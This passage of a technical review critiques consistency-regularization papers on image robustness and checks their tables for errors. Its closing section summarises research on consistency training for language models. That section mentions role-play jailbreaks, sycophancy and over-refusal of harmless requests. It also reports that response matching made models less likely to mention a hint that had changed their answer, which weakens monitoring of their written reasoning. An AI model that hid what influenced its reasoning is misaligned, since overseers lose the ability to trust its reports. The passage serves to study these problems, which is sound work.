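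Squared ℓ2 doesn't consistently get the highest invariance score either. It tied with ℓ1 at 1.00 on texture, but Wasserstein-1 and KL scored higher on CIFAR-10 contrast, and KL scored 0.72 on MNIST rotation, compared with 0.65 for squared ℓ2. On CIFAR-10 rotation, squared ℓ2 scored 0.55, the same as VA, whereas in the preprint the penalty had raised that score from 0.62 to 0.85. A stronger penalty may explain the difference, since the preprint's search included weights up to 10,000.

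### Worst-case training with and without the penalty

The preprint also compares worst-case augmentation without the penalty (VWA) and with it (RWA). Both search the whole transformation set, so the same transformations are available to both. Wang and colleagues switched off batch normalization and the usual CIFAR-10 augmentations for these runs, which is why the accuracies are lower than in the KDD paper. They don't report how much the results vary across seeds. Each cell again shows clean accuracy, worst-case accuracy and invariance.

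| Experiment | VWA | RWA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST texture | 99.2 / 99.0 / 1.00 | 99.1 / 99.1 / 1.00 |
| MNIST rotation | 94.7 / 94.0 / 0.64 | 99.4 / 98.8 / 0.93 |
| MNIST contrast | 84.0 / 80.8 / 0.38 | 99.4 / 98.9 / 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 texture | 60.5 / 58.1 / 1.00 | 66.3 / 63.6 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | 71.4 / 60.1 / 0.92 | 76.1 / 64.9 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 73.9 / 67.1 / 0.48 | 74.9 / 63.3 / 0.37 |

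Worst-case accuracy is higher with the penalty in five of the six experiments, and on MNIST rotation the invariance score rises from 0.64 to 0.93. This is the best evidence in either paper that models learn something from the penalty that they don't learn from augmentation alone.

The size of the effect is less certain. Another table in the preprint gives VWA's worst-case accuracy on MNIST contrast as 44.7% instead of 80.8%, so its training was probably unstable. Clean accuracy also rises in five of the six experiments, the opposite of the trade-off in the KDD paper. This is probably because VWA trains on an untouched image only when it is the hardest version, while the penalty always uses the original. Part of RWA's advantage may therefore come from training on more original images rather than from matching outputs.

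On CIFAR-10 contrast, the penalty lowered worst-case accuracy by 3.8 points and the invariance score by 0.11. Wang and colleagues blame the search, which kept selecting the most strongly dimmed images. But VWA uses the same search and did better, so the search can't be the whole explanation. The penalty may do harm by forcing the output for a clear image towards the output for one that the network can barely recognize.

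### Squared ℓ2 against ℓ1, and logits against softmax

In the preprint's ablation, Wang and colleagues changed one part of regularized vertex augmentation at a time. This table shows worst-case accuracy in percent for the four norm penalties, including the one their theory yields, the ℓ1 distance on softmax outputs.

| Experiment | VA | Squared ℓ2, logits | ℓ1, logits | Squared ℓ2, softmax | ℓ1, softmax |
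|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST texture | 99.06 | 99.04 | 98.97 | 98.98 | 99.04 |
| MNIST rotation | 93.36 | 95.25 | 95.32 | 93.89 | 94.24 |
| MNIST contrast | 98.37 | 98.23 | 97.76 | 98.39 | 98.44 |
| CIFAR-10 texture | 59.49 | 62.59 | 62.30 | 61.97 | 63.19 |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | 43.99 | 51.66 | 46.85 | 51.43 | 47.79 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 63.72 | 68.67 | 70.96 | 68.56 | 68.95 |

Squared ℓ2 on logits is strictly the best of the four distances only on CIFAR-10 rotation. The ℓ1 penalty on softmax outputs beats it in three experiments and ties with it in one. Squared ℓ2 on logits has the highest average over the six experiments, at 79.2% against 78.7% for ℓ1 on logits. Without CIFAR-10 rotation, ℓ1 on logits has the higher average, at 85.1% against 84.8%.

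The case for logits over softmax outputs is also weaker than the KDD paper suggests. In that paper, Wang and colleagues report that penalizing the softmax outputs, or the layer before the logits, gave "substantially worse" results, but they give no figures. In the preprint, squared ℓ2 on logits beats squared ℓ2 on softmax outputs in five of six experiments, by at most 1.4 points. The two papers' different weight ranges could explain the discrepancy. The squared ℓ2 distance between two probability vectors is never more than 2, so a penalty on softmax outputs may need a weight well above the KDD paper's maximum of 1.

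Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on transformations outside the training set, such as rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in the opposite direction. Squared ℓ2 on logits beat VA in five of six experiments, by as much as 17.9 points on CIFAR-10 contrast, but was 6.9 points worse on CIFAR-10 rotation. ℓ1 on logits did better than squared ℓ2 in both of those experiments, with 73.3% against 55.3% on contrast and 48.8% against 44.1% on rotation. When squared ℓ2 came first, its lead was less than 3 points.

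### Errors in the preprint's tables

The preprint gives two worst-case accuracies for squared ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 contrast, 68.67% in the ablation and 63.25% in the main results, although the clean accuracy and invariance score are the same in both places. The lower figure is also the ablation's result for the Wasserstein penalty, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row. Squared ℓ2 improves on VA by 5.0 points with the higher figure but does 0.5 points worse with the lower one. The KDD paper's gain of 5.7 points on the same task suggests that the higher figure is correct.

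The ablation lists a worst-case accuracy of 58.48% and a clean accuracy of 42.41% for KL divergence on CIFAR-10 rotation. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the untouched image is one of the transformations in the worst case. If the 58.48% were correct, KL would be the best penalty in that experiment.

KL's other results look unreliable too. On MNIST texture, its accuracy in the preprint is exactly 9.80% on every test. Zeros make up 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so the network evidently predicted "0" every time. The smallest of the nine weights, 10⁻⁴, should have had almost no effect on the network, so this looks like a numerical failure rather than a weakness of KL. KL divergence compares probabilities, and neither paper specifies how the researchers computed it from logits.

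The same failed run probably reappears in the KDD paper, where KL's invariance score on MNIST texture is 0.76 with a spread of 0.34. The failed network scored 0.28 in the preprint, and two scores of 1.00 with one of 0.28 give exactly that mean and spread. The accuracy of 68.7%, with a spread of 41 points, also fits two runs near 98% and one at 9.8%. On CIFAR-10 contrast, KL's worst-case accuracy rose from 11.4% in the preprint to 79.5% in the KDD paper. These experiments therefore can't overturn the result of Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, who found KL slightly ahead of squared ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

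## How does the method compare with other ways of making models robust?

In the KDD paper, Wang and colleagues compared RVA and RWA with other researchers' methods, each designed for one kind of change, such as rotation or unfamiliar texture. RWA beat most of them. But where the papers include enough results to check, most of the gain usually comes from the augmented data and a smaller part from the penalty. The best-known benchmark result, on ImageNet-C, depends on a number that the preprint attributes to two different methods.

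### Rotated images

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet34, a 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10 images rotated clockwise by up to 60 degrees. The three competing methods change the network itself to handle rotation. A Spatial Transformer learns to straighten or crop an image before classifying it. Group convolution applies each filter in several orientations. An Equivariant Transformer Network converts the image to coordinates in which a rotation becomes a simple shift. The table gives average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy, over rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction.

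| Network | No augmentation | With RVA | With RWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 45.4% | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Spatial Transformer | 45.9% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Group convolution | 38.5% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Equivariant Transformer | 56.9% | 65.1% | 57.7% |

The plain network with RWA beats every specialised network trained without augmentation. Group convolution with RWA does even better, so combining a specialised design with this training method can work better than using either alone. But RWA adds only 0.8 points to the Equivariant Transformer, while RVA adds 8.2.

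The KDD table omits augmentation without the penalty, but in the preprint Wang and colleagues report 63.9% for worst-case augmentation without the penalty (VWA) and 71.1% with it (RWA). RWA gains 25.7 points over the plain network, 18.6 from worst-case augmentation alone and 7.2 from the penalty. With the fixed 60-degree rotation, augmentation adds 12.2 points and the penalty adds 8.9.

The preprint also lists the accuracy at each angle. Averaging the clockwise and anticlockwise angles separately makes the comparison clearer, because no augmented network was trained on anticlockwise rotations.

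| Training | 0 to 60° clockwise | 15 to 60° anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 51.4% | 37.9% |
| VA | 72.2% | 39.4% |
| RVA | 80.3% | 49.4% |
| VWA | 84.6% | 38.2% |
| RWA | 88.3% | 49.7% |
| Equivariant Transformer | 69.3% | 56.5% |

Augmentation alone hardly helps with anticlockwise rotations, while adding the penalty gains at least 10 points. This is good evidence that the penalty teaches the network something about rotation in general. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty had the opposite effect in the preprint's ablation, which used a smaller network without batch normalization.

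The Equivariant Transformer is still the best of the six on anticlockwise rotations. RWA leads overall because its training included five of the nine test angles.

The competing methods' scores also changed between the two papers. The Equivariant Transformer averaged 63.6% in the preprint and 56.9% in the KDD paper, while group convolution rose from 28.5% to 38.5%. Wang and colleagues used an 18-layer network for group convolution in the preprint because the 34-layer version ran 100 times slower, so a larger network in the KDD paper may explain the rise. They don't explain the Equivariant Transformer's drop. Measured against the Equivariant Transformer's preprint score, RWA's lead shrinks from 14.2 points to about 7.5, and VWA's disappears.

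### Unfamiliar textures and sketches

Image classifiers often rely on texture where people would rely on shape. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and four rival methods:

- Stylized ImageNet trains on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings.
- LearnedMixin trains the main network jointly with a deliberately biased one, so that the main network has less reason to learn the bias.
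- RUBi gives less weight to examples that a biased network already gets right.
- ReBias trains the main network to represent images differently from a network that can see little except texture.

Weighted accuracy gives more weight to images with unusual textures. ImageNet-A contains photographs that most ImageNet classifiers misclassify, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
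|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 24.9% | 41.1% | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 24.6% | 40.5% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| LearnedMixin | 18.8% | 36.8% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| RUBi | 27.7% | 42.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| ReBias | 29.6% | 41.8% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| RVA | 28.0% | 42.5% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| RWA | 28.8% | 43.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

RWA comes first on three measures and second to ReBias on ImageNet-A. Where it leads, it beats the next-best method by only about one point, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. They also don't report results for augmentation without the penalty, and the preprint doesn't include this experiment, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

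A harder test uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with photographs for training and sketches for testing. The plain network gets 12.0% right, VWA 14.3% and RWA 14.9%. The penalty therefore accounts for about half a point of a 2.8-point gain. RWA beats information dropout, which adds learned noise inside the network (12.2%). It also beats two of Wang's earlier methods: HEX, which removes texture information from the network's representation (12.9%), and PAR, which discourages the network from classifying by small patches (13.1%).

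RWA does worse than RSC, which reaches 16.1%. During training, RSC mutes the features that the network relies on most, so the network has to use others. Three of the four researchers who developed RSC, Zeyi Huang, Wang and Xing, also co-wrote the KDD paper. RSC is missing from the preprint's table. The KDD abstract says the method's benefits "outrun those of the specially designed methods", which isn't true on this benchmark.

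### Corrupted images

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities, as *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each kind of corruption, the tester adds up the network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. If a network misclassifies 60% of the snowy images and AlexNet 80%, the ratio for snow is 0.75. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, times 100, and a lower score is better.

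The best competing method in the comparison is AugMix combined with stylized images, at 64.9. AugMix makes augmented copies by blending several chains of simple image operations. Wang and colleagues report 64.6 for RWA, but their tables are inconsistent about where that number comes from.

| Training | Preprint, summary table | Preprint, detailed table | KDD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
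| VA | 76.3 | 76.3 | not given |
| RVA | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| VWA | 74.8 | **64.6** | not given |
| RWA | **64.6** | 73.9 | **64.6** |

The penalty improves worst-case augmentation by 10.2 points according to the summary table, but makes it 9.3 points worse according to the detailed table. Both effects are much larger in size than the 0.7-point difference between VA and RVA.

A third possibility is that someone typed a new result over the wrong row of the detailed table. Wang and colleagues say that they overtook the rivals after further fine-tuning at lower learning rates. VWA may have first scored 74.8 and RWA 73.9, with RWA then reaching 64.6 after the fine-tuning. That would explain every number, but it would also mean that the penalty improved the score by about one point and the fine-tuning by about nine. This is a guess, and checking it would take the unpublished replication scripts.

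Even if the 64.6 belongs to RWA, a lead of 0.3 is too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the AugMix paper and report no repeated runs of their own. ImageNet-C results can vary a good deal between runs. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), eight random seeds of one method gave accuracies from 34.2% to 37.6%. AugMix with stylized images also has lower error than RWA on eight of the 15 kinds of damage, while RWA has lower error on six and they tie on one. RWA is clearly better on undamaged images, with 22.4% error against 25.2%. In the KDD appendix, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to tune these models much.

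Training on far more data has since improved results on both benchmarks much more than any of these methods did. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, reached 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch in 2021, and Meta's DINOv2 reached an mCE of 28.2 on ImageNet-C in 2023.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues tested whether RWA also helps with untransformed images. It raised accuracy from 75.6% to 77.2% for an 18-layer ResNet, from 77.4% to 78.2% for 50 layers and from 77.8% to 78.7% for 101 layers. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, clean accuracy fell in the texture and rotation experiments. The CIFAR-100 table again has no results for augmentation without the penalty, so the gain may come from the extra images. The table also lists RVA's accuracy as 100 for all three networks, which is almost certainly a placeholder that nobody replaced.

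### Comparing losses instead of outputs

DAIR, the method that Tianjian Huang and colleagues proposed in *Robustness Through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, compares the two losses, so it still works when a transformation changes the correct answer. Write L for the cross-entropy on the original and L′ for the cross-entropy on the copy, each measured against its own correct label. The objective for one pair is

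½L + ½L′ + λ(√L − √L′)².

If a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, the network can give the two images entirely different outputs with no penalty, as long as it is equally confident in the correct answer for each.

The square roots keep the penalty weak early in training, when both losses are large. Losses of 4 and 5 give a penalty of 0.06, while losses of 0 and 1 give a penalty of 1. The absolute difference would be 1 in both cases. In a test on rotated 6s and 9s, the version using the absolute difference did no better than random guessing when the penalty was given a large weight.

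The clearest result comes from a dialogue system that tracks what a user has asked for, such as a taxi to the airport. The researchers augmented the training data by scrambling the letters of place names, then tested the system on conversations in which American places replaced the original British ones. The system got every tracked item right in 48.4% of turns without augmentation, 53.1% with augmentation and 56.1% with DAIR. A KL penalty on the outputs lowered accuracy to 40.5%, because it trained the system to ignore the names it had to report.

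The pattern was the same for questions about photographs. For example, removing one of two zebras from a photograph changes the answer to "how many zebras?" from two to one. Of the questions the network answered correctly for the original photograph, it also answered 71.6% correctly for the edited one when trained with DAIR, 56.3% with augmentation alone and 34.8% with the KL penalty.

DAIR has no such advantage when the label stays the same. On photographs with the object pasted onto a random background, KL reached 65.4% accuracy, DAIR 63.5% and augmentation alone 58.1%. On the original photographs, DAIR led KL by 72.9% to 70.8%. DAIR is also a weaker constraint, since it depends only on the probability of the correct class and not on how the network divides the rest. The main tables compare DAIR with KL but not with squared ℓ2 on logits, so they don't show whether DAIR or squared ℓ2 would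 do better on Wang and colleagues' tasks.

In one DAIR experiment, Tianjian Huang and colleagues trained on MNIST digits rotated by any angle and tested on the same range, and no consistency penalty improved on plain augmentation. Wang and colleagues had found a clear gain on MNIST rotation from adding the penalty to worst-case augmentation, also with the same rotations in training and testing. The results may differ because worst-case augmentation without the penalty (VWA) trains on fewer original images than plain augmentation does. This strengthens the suspicion that the version with the penalty (RWA) outperforms VWA partly because it trains on more original images.

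### Later consistency losses for images

The squared ℓ2 loss on paired outputs is still a standard component. *SimCP-NS*, a method for tracing neurons in three-dimensional electron microscope images, applies it to both the network's internal representations and its predictions.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) addresses the penalty's failure to widen margins. Its method, MaCS, combines a consistency loss with a second penalty on narrow margins. Margins grew by 58% while the logits grew by only 5%, so larger logits alone don't explain the wider margins. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.2% for one modern network and from 40.5% to 42.7% for a 34-layer ResNet. Part of the gain may come from training with noise and blur, which resemble some of the test corruptions.

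### Consistency training for language models

Work on chatbots now uses the same idea, where the "transformed copy" is a prompt with something irrelevant added. For example, a user might mention which answer they favour, and the model agrees even though that answer is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A user might also put a harmful request inside a role-playing story to get past the model's refusal, which is a jailbreak.

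Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a squared ℓ2 penalty on the model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Activation consistency training works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model in training on the altered prompt.
3. Penalize the average squared ℓ2 distance between the two sets of activations, over all layers and over the stretch of text with which both prompts end.

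The stored activations stay fixed, so the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking both sets of activations together, as it could in Wang and colleagues' method.

Irpan and colleagues compared this with an existing method, bias-augmented consistency training, which trains the model to write the same response to the altered prompt as it wrote to the clean one. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. Bias-augmented consistency training was much stronger against jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

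| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching responses | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

In a smaller model, matching the responses pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart. A model can therefore give stable answers without having an invariant representation, as with Wang and colleagues' image classifiers. Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt, so for jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the examples where the model had refused the plain request.

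Neither this paper nor the DAIR paper cites Wang and colleagues. Irpan and colleagues trace their approach to other work on consistency from 2020, so their method seems to have developed independently of Wang's.

If the clean response never mentions the user's hint, training a model to match the whole response also teaches it not to mention the hint. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way became less likely to mention the hint even when it had changed their answer. This makes the hint's influence harder to spot for anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning.

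Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 40% of its responses with the hint and 5% without it, a gap of 0.35. The reward for a response is −0.35 multiplied by 1 − 0.4 if the response follows the hint, or by 0 − 0.4 if it doesn't. A response that follows the hint therefore gets a reward of −0.21 and one that ignores it gets +0.14, whatever else the response contains. Like DAIR, the method constrains only the property that should stay the same and leaves the rest of the output free.

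Imran and colleagues trained two open models on one kind of hint and tested them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching reduced hint-following about as much as response matching did. On GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced it on average. Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned the new kinds of hint, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained kind less often. Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, while response matching needed at least 2,000, but rate matching required 256 sampled responses per question.
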